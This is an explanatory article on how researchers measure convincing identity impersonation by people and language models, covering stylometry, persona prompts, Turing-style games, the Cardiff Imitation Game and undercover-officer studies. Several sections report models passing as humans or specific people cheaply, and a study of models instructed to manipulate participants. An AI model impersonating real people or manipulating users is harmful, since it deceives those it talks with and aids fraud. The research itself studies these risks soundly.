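# Measuring how convincingly language models impersonate demographic and regional identities

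## What identity impersonation is and what can be measured

Identity impersonation means presenting text or speech as the work of a particular person, or of a member of some group, when its real producer is neither. People have long done this by letter and telephone, some to commit fraud and others, such as undercover police officers, as part of their job. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too when a user tells them whom to write as. It is hard to measure how convincing the result is because "convincing" can mean several things.

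Take an invented comment on a local forum:

> 67, Hungarian on both sides, Akron all my life. Dad was at the rubber plant til it closed and he STILL mowed the devil strip every saturday .. now nobody bothers

A reader can judge four things here: claimed identity, local knowledge, dialect and personal style. The writer claims an age, an ethnicity and a city, but nothing in the text proves them. The writer also shows some local knowledge of Akron, Ohio, which was a rubber town, and a neighbour could test it by asking which plant. "Devil strip", the local name for the grass between sidewalk and street, is dialect. The two dots with a space before them, the capitalised "STILL" and the lowercase s in "Saturday" are personal style. Another 67-year-old Hungarian-American from the same street might also say "devil strip", but would probably not use the same dots.

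An impostor can fake one part of an identity, such as education, and still reveal another, such as regional dialect. In the 1970s a kidnapper in Illinois left ransom notes with "kan", "kops" and "dautter" in them, yet spelled "precious" and "watching" correctly and punctuated normally. He was an educated writer pretending to have less schooling, according to PBS's *from sea to shining sea*. His drop-off point was a trash can "on the devil strip", a phrase people use mainly in Akron, according to CREST's *forensic authorship analysis*. The linguist Roger Shuy asked investigators whether any suspect was an educated man from that city. One was, and he confessed when they confronted him, Michigan Public (2025) reports.

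### Dialect, idiolect and the measurement of style

*Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) adopts a broad definition of dialect as a social or regional variety of a language. A dialect includes grammar and sounds as well as words. For example, "the lawn needs mowed" is ordinary grammar in much of Ohio and western Pennsylvania. Everyone speaks a dialect, and every dialect has its own rules, though people tend to think of dialect as something others speak or as standard speech with mistakes. An outsider who imitates a dialect by adding mistakes to standard speech will say things that no native speaker would.

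An idiolect is the language of one individual, or more narrowly the features "which distinguish one individual from others", in a definition quoted by *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026). A single odd word is seldom enough to distinguish someone. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, whose manifesto shared twelve expressions with his other writings, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". Many people write "presumably", but the twelve expressions together pointed to Kaczynski. Idiolects also vary with the listener, because speakers shift their language towards or away from that of the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation.

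Stylometry turns such habits into numbers, often by counting function words such as "the", "of" and "you". Writers choose these words without thinking, which makes them hard to fake. One classic measure, Burrows's Delta, works as follows. For each of *n* common words, the analyst works out how far each text's usage lies from the average of a comparison collection, in standard deviations (a z-score), and then averages the gaps between text A and text B:

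Δ = (1/*n*) Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|

If text A uses "of" 1.5 standard deviations more often than average and text B uses it 0.5 standard deviations more often than average, that word contributes a gap of 1.0. A small Δ over many words suggests that the same author wrote both texts.

A style embedding does a similar job with learned features. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, and is trained to make the lists similar for texts by the same author and different for texts by different authors. The Akron writer's complaint about lawns should then be closer to the same writer's pie recipe than to a neighbour's complaint about lawns. People who write alike often write about the same things, which makes style hard to separate from topic, so some developers train only on same-author pairs with different topics. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models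 on 96 datasets. No embedding was best at everything, so whether two styles "match" depends on the embedding used. On a small test of finding an author's other texts, one specialised embedding ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, against 59% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.2.

Researchers often report such tests as an AUC. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026), which had models play customers with different personalities, explains the AUC as the chance that a random pair of conversations by the same persona looks more alike than a random pair by different personas. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.8 means the test is right four times in five, and 1 means it is always right. The AUC doesn't measure how many innocent writers a particular cut-off would flag. For court work, forensic analysts prefer a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the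 evidence is under two explanations.

### Two ways to make a model write as someone

A persona prompt, the less resource-intensive method, tells the model whom to write as through a label, description or examples. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of one to three sentences that combined an occupation or hobby with a trait such as age, schooling or native language. One such description might be of a retired teacher whose first language is Spanish. They wanted varied test questions and do not claim that the results reflect how such people write.

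A persona prompt can greatly increase how often people mistake a model for a human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a model at once and then pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt and 36% of the time when it had only a minimal instruction. But nobody asked the judges whether the writer belonged to the group in the prompt, and a model could pass as human without being convincing as a member of that group.

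Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on chosen texts. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a volunteer's 72,652 private messages from about ten years. Fine-tuning a small model on them captured the volunteer's tone and brevity in daily chat. Letting the unchanged model look up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences, and combining the two methods worked best overall.

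In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate social media users. They found that persona descriptions and fine-tuning could fail to make the replies more realistic, or even make them easier to detect. This conflicts less than it seems with Guo and colleagues' result, because Guo and colleagues asked friends whether a reply sounded like one man they knew, while Pagan and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether a machine had written it.

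### A real person or an invented member of a group

When a model impersonates a real person, people can compare its output with how that person writes or speaks. Friends can judge whether the person would put things that way, and an analyst can use authorship verification, which means deciding whether a disputed text is by the author of a set of known texts.

The pensioner from Akron is invented and has no friends or earlier writings to check an impersonation against, so the only available standard is how people of that description write, and they do not all write alike. Invented people are easy to produce in bulk. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated 743,010 of them, each with a background and typing habits, to make training conversations for chatbots more varied. They state that the personas are not claims about how members of any nationality, region, gender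 or profession communicate. A profile can be detailed and internally consistent even if nobody has checked it against real members of the group.

### Acceptance, match and exposure

Evidence on impersonation comes from measuring whether people accept the identity, whether the language matches how the group or person really writes, and whether an automated test flags the text as inauthentic.

Whether an imitation is accepted depends heavily on who judges it. Guo and colleagues showed similar imitations of a volunteer to seven of the volunteer's acquaintances and to five strangers who had read a short profile. The strangers ranked one system's replies above the volunteer's own, while the acquaintances ranked the real replies first. The panels were very small, but the difference is in the expected direction, and it is the reason for using insider judges, who belong to the group being imitated.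 The Imitation Game, an experiment from sociology, summarizes their verdicts as a pass rate.

Insiders can be wrong all the same. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people in Finland question a fellow participant and a model posing as a Finn, all in Finnish. At the end 17 picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided, which is what guessing would produce. In 23 of the individual exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right in 2 of them and wrong in 15. They knew their own language perfectly well. What they had wrong was their idea of what a model can write. (The software also kept the model's answers to about the same length as the human's, which may have helped it.)

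Match with real usage has to be measured across many texts. A single comment containing "devil strip" is plausible, but if a thousand comments by supposed Akron residents all contain it, they are a caricature, even if no reader objects to any one of them. The same applies to opinions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) discusses the risk that a persona may call up the stereotype a model associates with a group and miss the group's own perspective. The test there compares the group's whole spread of answers with the model's. If 60% of a group find a joke offensive and 40% do not, a model that answers "offensive" every time matches the majority but misses the disagreement within the group. Following instructions is not enough either, since Konnelly and colleagues found that a model could keep closely to a specified style and still sound unnatural.

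Two kinds of automated test are easy to confuse. Authorship verification assesses whether a particular person wrote a text, while machine-text detection assesses whether a language model wrote it, whatever identity the text claims. Neither assesses whether the writer is, for example, 67 or from Akron. Genuine members of a group can also fail machine-text detection. Mikros describes a 2023 test in which detectors labelled many English essays by Chinese students as machine-written, with one detector flagging nearly 98% of the essays.

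PersonaFactory shows that text can pass as human to readers and still differ measurably from real messages. Doan and colleagues asked AI experts to sort model-written rewrites from real chat messages. The experts took the rewrites for human 59% of the time and were right in 55% of all cases, barely better than chance. These percentages are rough because they come from only 11 responses across nine languages. A trained classifier did separate the rewrites from the messages they came from, and the rewrites contained emoji more often than real users' messages do.

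The opposite also occurs. Among the models that Pagan and colleagues tested, some of the harder ones to detect were also among those whose topics and emotional tone differed most from human writing. Most of these were small models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better on both measures, but the finding that the two can disagree should still hold.

### What a model adds to a human impostor

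People could impersonate others before language models existed, so studies of misuse should measure how much better, cheaper or more widespread impersonation becomes when the impostor has a model.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a machine's impersonation of a particular person with a friend's. In its game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players who both claim to be the same friend, on a topic such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof. Among groups of real friends, the human impostor won 13 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built a system to play their lead author, using his old messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Interrogators chose the system over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author himself over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from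 chance, so we can't tell whether the system was better than a friend or worse than the author himself. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also long out of date. When friends caught the system, they mostly complained that it exaggerated, for example by using too many emojis or saying "Yo bruh" three times.

The difference in cost is clearer. Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents, and the system sent about fourteen messages a game when it played against a friend, so a conversation cost roughly 55 cents if every message took one call. Each recruited participant in those rounds received ten dollars. The comparison is loose because this was a research payment, not a market wage, but the gap is wide. The system also ran two conversations at once as separate copies, while the author had to keep up with both by himself.

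The impersonation required 434,085 messages from eleven years, along with a questionnaire and a life story that the target supplied willingly. Few impostors have such material about a real victim. Impersonating an invented person requires none of it, so Doan and colleagues could produce about 1.24 million conversations.

The gain also depends on who the impostor is. Someone who grew up in Akron needs no help to sound local, but someone on another continent writing in a second language might gain a lot. Segersven and Henttonen note that language most reliably gave human impostors away in earlier imitation experiments, whereas in their own study it misled the judges in the model's favour. If that holds more widely, models help impostors most with language, which used to be their weakest point.

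Wellyanto and colleagues point out that laboratory results may understate the danger, because their interrogators knew that somebody was lying, while ordinary readers are not looking for deception. But a real forum also offers clues that the laboratory removes, such as an account's age and posting history.

### Ability, willingness and harm

A model's ability to impersonate someone, its willingness to do so when asked, and any resulting harm are separate matters. Segersven and Henttonen's model cooperated with a request that described a university study. This is some evidence of its ability but almost no evidence of how it would respond to a fraudster, because the model might refuse or the fraudster might not mention the fraud.

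The best evidence for keeping the measurements separate comes from research on manipulation, a related subject. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others with a model given only a hidden goal. The researchers measured how often the model used such tactics and, separately, how much people changed their beliefs and actions. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change. The same could easily be true of impersonation. A flawless comment from an invented pensioner may change nobody's mind, and someone who gets a clumsy message from a fake grandson at a vulnerable moment can still lose their savings.

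Harm is also the hardest of the three to study. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically harm participants, so they used proxies such as small commitments of money. Evidence of serious losses has to come from real incidents, which have no control group.

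## People passing as members of another group: the Imitation Game

In 1950 Alan Turing described a parlour game in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman. The woman answers as herself, the man pretends to be a woman, and the judge has to work out which is which. Turing replaced one of the players with a computer, and the result became the Turing test. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and other sociologists at Cardiff University use the all-human version, which they call the Imitation Game, to measure how well members of one social group can pass as members of another.

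### How the game works

The simplest game has three players, who type to each other from separate computers. The interrogator and the "non-pretender" belong to the same group, for example blind people. The pretender is an outsider who answers as if they belonged to it. The interrogator makes up the questions, usually six to eight in about an hour, then says which player is which, why, and how confident they are. Because insiders decide what to ask, the researchers don't need to know the group. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, tell judges not to look for signs of lying and to go only by how well each player understands the group's life.

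Live games are slow, and members of a minority can be hard to recruit. For large studies the researchers therefore split the game into four steps:

1. Insiders play live games. The researchers keep their questions and genuine answers and leave the live verdicts out of the score.
2. About 200 outsiders each answer one set of those questions online, as pretenders.
3. Software pairs each pretender's answers with the genuine answers to the same questions, which gives about 200 different dialogues.
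4. About 50 new insiders judge eight dialogues each, so that two people judge every dialogue.

The final judges' guesses give the pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

"Don't know" answers count toward the total number of judgments. If judges are right 110 times, wrong 70 times and answer "don't know" 20 times, the pass rate is 1 − (110 − 70)/200, or 80%. The pass rate is 0% if judges are always right and 100% if they are wrong as often as right.

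The pass rate in this example is 80%, although only 35% of the guesses were wrong. The formula can be rearranged as (2 × wrong guesses + don't knows) / all guesses, so a "don't know" counts half as much as a wrong guess. Collins and colleagues wanted a score that would not depend on how hesitant people are in a given place. If ten judges who would have been right and ten who would have been wrong all say "don't know" instead, the pass rate stays at 80%. But if only the ten who would have been right do so, it rises to 85%, even though the number of wrong guesses hasn't changed.

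### Interactional expertise

In a small study, the pass rate was 86% for blind people pretending to be sighted and 13% for sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins and colleagues attribute the gap to exposure, since blind people have spent their whole lives hearing sighted people talk, while most sighted people seldom hear blind people talk about their lives.

This explanation draws on the idea of interactional expertise, fluency in the language people use to talk about a practice. Someone can have it without being able to do the practice, like a good sports coach who never played. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the term to Collins's fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the full-size detectors might suffer from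 unknown sources of noise. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level needed, and that the greater length of the new machines would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of running the detector that the big machines would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could bring noise of its own, though he thought dealing with it would take hard work, not new physics. A layman could have learned from a book what noise is, but Collins credits his long immersion among the physicists for knowing what to ask next.

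Collins later played the game posing as a gravitational wave physicist. Nine physicists in the field compared his answers with those of a real colleague. Seven could not tell them apart, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The conditions helped him, as Collins and Evans acknowledge: the rules barred mathematical questions, nobody asked about his PhD supervisor, and the organizers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The test showed that he understood the physics, but because of the editing it could not show that he wrote like a physicist.

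Collins and Evans also propose a bolder version of the idea, the "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that someone who has only ever talked with practitioners can, in principle, become as fluent as the practitioners in any test that uses only language. Collins and Evans did not really believe it. They ran the games with blind people partly to find out where it failed, and were surprised by the 86%.

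A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that figure. In *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), eight blind and eight sighted people described aloud how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once as a member of the other group. Then 221 judges assessed the descriptions one at a time. Sighted judges told blind pretenders from genuine sighted people better than chance, with a sensitivity score of 0.67, where 0 is guessing. A judge with that score who favoured neither answer would be right about 63% of the time. Blind judges scored 0.94 against sighted pretenders, which is equivalent to about 68%. The difference is in the same direction as in the Cardiff game but much smaller, and the margins of error overlap.

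One blind participant's truthful account described using the straight part of the curb to line up with a guide dog, and waving a hand forward to show drivers what was about to happen. The same person's account as a sighted walker was far shorter and mostly described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a turning driver. Arsal and colleagues suggest that bodily experience may matter, since a sighted person can shut their eyes but someone blind from birth has never seen. A simpler possible explanation is that people rarely explain aloud how they cross a street, so blind people may have had little talk to learn from. The judges also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the researchers had set the only task. The experiment fairly challenges the claim that blind people can pass as sighted on any subject, but it is a weaker challenge to the claim that they usually can in conversation.

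### Sexuality, nationality and religion

The larger studies used the game with groups that mix more. Collins and colleagues expected straight men to pass as gay more easily in Cardiff than in Wroclaw in Poland, where attitudes to homosexuality were very different. About 200 straight men in each city answered as if they were gay, and 40 gay men judged their answers. The pass rates were 65% in Cardiff and 58% in Wroclaw, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

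Straight men pretending to be gay scored about the same in Wroclaw and Cardiff, but gay men in the two cities asked different questions. In Wroclaw, 59% of the gay men's questions asked for something from the player's own life, against 32% in Cardiff, and 18% were about coming out, against 6%. Gay men in Cardiff asked more about preferences and sex. The similar scores show only that straight men in each city were about equally good at answering the questions local gay men chose to ask, so a pretender who did well in Cardiff might have done badly in Wroclaw.

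*Bonfire Night and Burns Night* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compared English and Scottish identities using games run in Edinburgh and Southampton after the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence. English people found it harder to pass as Scottish than Scots did to pass as English. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that Scots are more conscious of having a distinct identity.

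In *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, which used games about religion, Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019) reject the claim that minorities always know majorities better than majorities know them. They argue that the result depends on whether people actively maintain a group or merely fall into a category. Churchgoers, for instance, have services, habits and arguments that an interrogator can ask about. "Not religious" may be easy to imitate because there is little to get wrong, and the same could be true of "sighted" and perhaps of "English". If so, a high pass rate sometimes reflects how easy the group is to imitate rather than the impostor's skill.

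The results seem to be repeatable. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, ran games on religion in several European countries and again about a year later. They expected non-Christians to pass as Christian more easily where Christianity is part of everyday life. Despite some anomalies, the results fitted what surveys had led them to expect.

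### Who writes the questions

The pass rate depends heavily on how the researchers run the live games. At the University of Granada, Collins and colleagues ran games in which men posed as women before female judges and women posed as men before male judges. In one version, individual students wrote the questions and gave the genuine answers. In the other, small groups discussed and agreed on both. Six months later, the researchers repeated the group version with new players.

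| Judges | Questions and genuine answers from | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Individuals | 81 | 30 | 56 | 68% |
| Women | Groups | 59 | 7 | 15 | 36% |
| Women | Groups, repeat | 86 | 12 | 27 | 41% |
| Men | Individuals | 82 | 49 | 72 | 84% |
| Men | Groups | 51 | 15 | 19 | 57% |
| Men | Groups, repeat | 64 | 19 | 29 | 60% |

(The counts in the first, second, fourth and fifth rows are averages of two rounds of judging, so they reproduce the pass rates only to within a point or two.)

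Group play cut the pass rate by roughly half for men posing as women and by about a third for women posing as men. The pretenders were ordinary individuals in every case, and their ability had not changed. Collins and colleagues conclude that pass rates are comparable only between games with similar protocols.

A pass rate can also easily be misread as the share of verdicts in which the impersonator fooled the judge. Men answering individual women's questions scored 68%, but the judges picked the man as the real woman in only 18% of their verdicts. A third of the verdicts were "don't know", and these made up about half of the score.

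Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Groups and Individuals*, compared how groups and individuals played 84 live gender games with British undergraduates. Groups asked more questions with a factual answer and fewer about personal tastes and experiences. Their members may have found while talking that their own hobbies varied too much for a question about hobbies to expose an impostor. Groups also avoided embarrassment. Questions about sex and sexuality made up more than three times as large a share of the questions from women playing alone as of those from women in groups, who kept to safe topics such as contraception.

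Better questions explain only part of the fall in the pass rate. The groups also had to agree on one genuine answer, which removed the odd but true things that individuals say about themselves. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Typical answers and missing style

This points to a weakness in any test that relies on insider judges. Non-pretenders are told to answer as themselves, not as a typical member of the group, so a woman with unusual tastes may look like the impostor while a man who gives the expected answer looks genuine. Evans and colleagues think that the answers groups agree on lean towards what members believe is normal for people like them. An impostor who knows the stereotype has an advantage over a real member who doesn't fit it. This advantage should be greatest where the group is diverse and the judge has a narrow idea of it.

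The players in the large games were mostly young and nearly all university students. Collins and colleagues say that relying on students biases the data towards the educated and well-off. A student who passes as another kind of student at the same university doesn't have to disguise much about their age, schooling or slang. The pass rates are therefore almost no evidence of whether a 20-year-old could pass as the 67-year-old from Akron.

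The game also leaves out much of what exposes impostors elsewhere. Judges are told to weigh substance, and players type their answers, so nobody can hear a faked accent. In the large studies, the final judges read a finished transcript and cannot follow up on a vague reply. A high pass rate is therefore good evidence that outsiders know what insiders would say, but much weaker evidence that they could say it in the insiders' own words under live questioning.

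### A language model as the pretender

No published study appears to have run the full four-step game with a language model pretending to belong to a social group. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a model the pretender's role, but it had to pass as one real man among his friends. The Finnish experiment by Segersven and Henttonen, in which a model posed as a Finn, comes closer. The model's pass rate would be 97% by the Cardiff formula. But the judges were trying to tell a person from a machine, not a Finn from a foreigner, and there were no foreign human pretenders to compare the model with.

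Collins's theory suggests that models should struggle with specialist groups, because they have read what such groups publish but have never taken part in their conversations. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They asked a panel of models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun circling a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO could not detect a system that heavy. One or two models noticed the first problem, and none noticed the second.

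This is weak evidence. The prompt asked for a write-up, not a check, and a model may accept a false premise that it would reject if asked about it directly. No judges compared the answers with a physicist's, and newer models may do better. Gravitational wave physicists are also a small community that settles much of its business face to face, whereas gay men, Scots and blind people have written a great deal online about their lives. A model could have been trained on far more of these accounts than most outsiders ever hear.

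Researchers could use the four-step game to settle this question with fairly little extra work, because they can reuse the insiders' questions and genuine answers. A model could answer the same question sets as the 200 human outsiders, and the same insiders could judge both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. The difference between the two pass rates would measure how much more convincing a model is than an untrained human impostor.

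## Undercover officers learning to write as someone else

British police sometimes take over a teenager's chat account, once the teenager is safe, and keep talking to a suspect until they can arrange an arrest. The officer has to write as the teenager to someone who already knows how the teenager writes. Style, which the Imitation Game mostly leaves out, can therefore reveal the officer.

The linguists Nicci MacLeod and Tim Grant taught part of a national training course for these officers. Their *Linguistic levels of identity assumption* (2017) compares how seven trainees wrote before and after this teaching. In the exercise, trainees had about two hours to study some thirty pages of a real girl's chat logs from a closed case, then chatted as her for an hour or more with an instructor who played the suspect. The course briefs the instructors to be suspicious and challenging, according to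 Grant and MacLeod's *Language and Online Identities* (2020).

The trainees did the exercise once without linguistic training and again three months later, after a training session of three to four hours. The linguists gave them a form for recording the girl's habits. It covered her spelling and vocabulary, the purpose of her messages, which topics she raised, took up or turned down, how long her turns were, and how she opened and closed a chat.

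### Spelling and vocabulary

The girl used no capital letters, apostrophes, commas or full stops. She shortened many words but wrote plenty of others in full, and the trainees mostly noticed the shortened ones.

| Feature | The girl | Trainees before | Trainees after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lol" | Never | Five of seven used it | Once in all the chats |
| "yes", as a share of all forms of "yes" | 9% | Never | Some use |
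| "yeh", as a share of all forms of "yes" | Never | 14% | Still their second choice |
| "wht", as a share of all forms of "what" | 100% (16 of 16) | 12% | 43% |
| "-ing" words written without the g | 18% | Almost 90% | Just under 70% |

Even before training, the trainees had noticed that she usually wrote "yes" as "yh". They missed her rarer forms, including the standard "yes", and instead used "yeh", which she never wrote. They made similar mistakes with "no". She used the standard spelling about two-thirds of the time, and her most common alternative was "nahh". Before training, the group spelled "no" seven different ways, but never as "nahh". Afterwards they used the standard spelling more often, as she did, but their second choice was "nooo" rather than "nahh".

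Training almost eliminated "lol" and completely eliminated "wot", which had been the trainees' most common spelling of "what". But they mostly replaced "wot" with "what", which the girl never wrote either. They may have learned that teenagers use more standard spelling than adults expect, but not learned this girl's habits well enough to know that she didn't use the standard spelling of "what".

### Purpose, topic and timing

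A message can have the right spelling and still do something the supposed writer seldom does. MacLeod and Grant sorted messages by whether they stated something, asked a question, gave an order or made a request, made a promise, expressed a feeling, or just acknowledged what the other person said. The girl generally mixed these. Several trainees asked one question after another, because they needed a meeting place, a time and a phone number. For example, the invented messages "wht time", "wht station" and "whts ur number" match her spelling of "what", but together they sound like a police interview.

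Before training, the trainees showed almost no sign of having considered purpose. Afterwards, most came closer to the girl's mix, though some still asked many questions in a row.

Trainees also had trouble with topics. They brought up travel plans and other practical matters that she had not raised, and avoided some subjects that appeared in her earlier chats. They improved after training, but they kept asking the practical questions because the operation depended on the answers. An impostor usually wants something from the conversation that the real person did not, and asking for it can reveal the impostor however well the request is worded.

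The instructors' reactions show what a suspicious reader might notice. Before training, one instructor, still in character, remarked "you askin a lot today", and another complained that the typing was better than usual. In written feedback, one criticised too much "text speak" and another too much punctuation. After training, none of the instructors' evaluations mentioned spelling or punctuation. Most of the remaining challenges were about behaviour, such as refusing a phone call or replying slowly ("you hurt ur hand, u got slower at typing?").

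These results come from seven people imitating one girl. No comparison group repeated the exercise without the linguistic teaching, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Most trainees also worked alone the first time, but in the second round two trainees shared each chat and swapped halfway through. MacLeod and Grant were also evaluating their own course. The study is therefore better evidence of the mistakes impostors make than of how much training helps. It doesn't measure how often a real suspect would notice an impostor, because the instructors knew they were talking to trainees. MacLeod and Grant had no examples of a suspect exposing an officer in a real operation, and they point out that a suspect who did so would probably just stop replying.

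### Stereotypes and proportions

MacLeod and Grant think the trainees fell back on stereotypes of teenage girls and of online chat. "Lol", "wot" and "yeh" fit the popular idea of how a teenager types, but the teenager they were impersonating used none of them. Because such features are plausible for the group, readers can easily miss the mistake unless they know the individual or have a record of her writing.

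The trainees also misused features that were really hers. She sometimes wrote "lookin", so a single "lookin" proves nothing, but the trainees missed how seldom she dropped the g. Suppose a suspicious reader sees five "-ing" words, four of them missing the g. If each word is an independent choice, someone who drops the g 18% of the time, as she did, would produce this result about 0.4% of the time. An untrained impostor who drops it 90% of the time would produce it about 33% of the time, making the result roughly 76 times as probable. Language models make a similar mistake when they overuse the features of a dialect.

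Stereotypes can nevertheless help an impostor whose judges are strangers. *Assessing Gender Authenticity in Computer-Mediated Language Use* (Herring and Martinson, 2004) analysed 39 rounds of an online game in which players presented themselves as men or as women, some of them truthfully. Players of both sexes gave answers that fitted the stereotype of the gender they presented. In the rounds about men, 72% of the top-rated players' answers were stereotypically male, compared with 50% of the other players' answers. In the rounds about women, stereotyped answers made no reliable difference to ratings.

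The players were less successful at changing their style. When everyone was presenting as a man, the real men averaged 15.8 words a message and the women 11.8. The judges could have used this difference, but they seem to have relied on stereotypes instead, including the belief that men write less. They misjudged 53% of the 47 performances the researchers could score. A stereotyped answer may therefore persuade a stranger but alert someone who knows the person. Acquaintances and strangers disagreed in a similar way about Guo and colleagues' imitations.

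### Leakage, resources and constraints

A trainee in the police study may have written "lol" because teenagers supposedly do, or because the trainee always writes it. Researchers need to know how impostors write as themselves to tell these apart, but MacLeod and Grant compared the trainees only with the girl.

In *Assuming Identities Online* (2016), Grant and MacLeod describe tests with 12 undergraduates, 12 postgraduates in forensic linguistics and 12 police trainees, working in threes. One person, the judge, chatted online with a second for fifteen minutes. At some point a third took over the second's keyboard and tried to continue in the same style. The judge knew a switch would come and had to say when it happened, how confident they were, and what gave it away.

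Each impostor played under three conditions: with no preparation, after watching the other person type, and after having about a week to study that person's earlier chats. The preliminary results resemble those from the police course. Impostors without linguistic training copied spelling, capitals, abbreviations and punctuation, but tended to ignore the purpose of messages and the choice of topics. Postgraduates, who had such training, made notes on both.

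For judges, too, spelling and punctuation usually raised suspicion first, but 69% of judgements in the undergraduate group mentioned timing or message length. The experiment itself may have caused some of this, since handing over a keyboard takes a moment. But the police instructor who joked about a hurt hand had noticed timing as well. Judges who see only a finished transcript cannot use timing, which matters when comparing a model with a human impostor.

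The participants also chatted as themselves, so Grant and MacLeod could see which habits impostors brought with them. One person being imitated put commas between clauses and did not use initialisms such as "lol" or "brb", while the impostor normally did the reverse. While imitating, the impostor began to use some commas but kept using initialisms. Grant and MacLeod use the term "leakage" for impostors' own habits showing through, which produces a hybrid of two people's styles. Researchers could test a language model for leakage by looking for habits that appear in its ordinary writing and its imitation but not in the target's real messages.

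Grant and MacLeod, in *Resources and constraints in linguistic identity performance* (2018), offer a theory of why leakage happens. They reject the idea that belonging to a group determines how someone writes, but also the idea that people create a new identity in every conversation. In their account, people build an identity in language out of the resources they have, which come in four kinds:

- their history with language, including family, places, schooling and work;
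- their body and brain, including memory;
- the setting, such as a chat, a courtroom or a journal article;
- the people they are addressing and the communities they take part in.

Resources also limit what a person can do. Someone who has never learned a dialect cannot draw on it, and using one resource can rule out another. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, for example, a speaker naming the letter H had to say either "aitch", which marked them as Protestant, or "haitch", which marked them as Catholic. Setting and audience can change from one conversation to the next, but a person's language history and brain usually change slowly. Grant and MacLeod think these slower-changing resources explain why someone remains recognisable across very different conversations.

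An impostor therefore has to acquire resources that the target has and suppress those that the target lacks. Studying chat logs helps mainly with the first task. The person in the comma example learned to add commas but could not stop using initialisms.

The theory also limits what an analyst can infer from dialect. Dialect is evidence of the language a writer has access to, which can include the dialects of groups the writer doesn't belong to. In one case Grant and MacLeod worked on, an unknown writer repeatedly used the phrase "bad-minded people", which they recognised as Jamaican English. They concluded that the writer had been in contact with Jamaican English, but chose not to infer the writer's ethnicity. He turned out to be a black British man of Jamaican origin, but their conclusion would also have fitted a white British reggae fan.

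Grant and MacLeod say that the comma example is far from proof of their theory. A simpler explanation, that habits are hard to break, predicts the same hybrid. Their theory also predicts that the features most consistent over time should be those that depend on slow-changing resources such as upbringing, but one impostor's commas and initialisms cannot test this.

### Imitating a friend on WhatsApp

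*Disguise and imitation of language style in WhatsApp messages* (De Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen, 2023), a Dutch experiment, compared people's ordinary writing with their imitations on a larger scale. Police had consulted the researchers about messages sent from the phones of people who may already have been dead. The researchers asked 120 students to write to their mother and to a friend about a change of weekend plans, and then to send similar messages from the phone of "Lieke", a friend who had supposedly died, so that she would seem to be alive.

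Some students only had to disguise their own style, without seeing anything Lieke had written. Others had fifteen minutes to study a few pages of chats by the real student behind the pseudonym, and could keep the pages beside them as they wrote. Some did both tasks.

On average, disguise did not significantly change message length, punctuation or the number of emojis. De Boer and colleagues note that the average may hide individual changes, since some students may have added a feature that others removed. Imitation had clearer effects. Messages to the friend contained more exclamation marks and fewer commas and full stops, and students split their messages to the mother into more texts with shorter sentences.

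The openings changed most. When writing as themselves, about half the students opened the message to their mother in a way that nobody else did. When imitating Lieke, all but four used an opening from her chats. One of the four copied Lieke's mother by mistake, opening with "Hey lief!" ("Hey sweetheart!"), which was what she called Lieke.

Between 95% and 98% of the students' imitations contained at least one emoji or typed emoticon, compared with about 25% of Lieke's messages to her mother and 50% of those to her friend. Part of this gap may reflect how much each message contained, since Lieke was chatting back and forth, while each student had to fit a whole piece of news into one message or a short series. If an imitation held as much as four of Lieke's messages, and she chose emojis independently in each, at least one emoji would appear about 68% of the time to her mother and 94% of the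 time to her friend. Under these assumptions, the students overused emojis to the mother but not to the friend. De Boer and colleagues also warn that what looks overdone may be in proportion.

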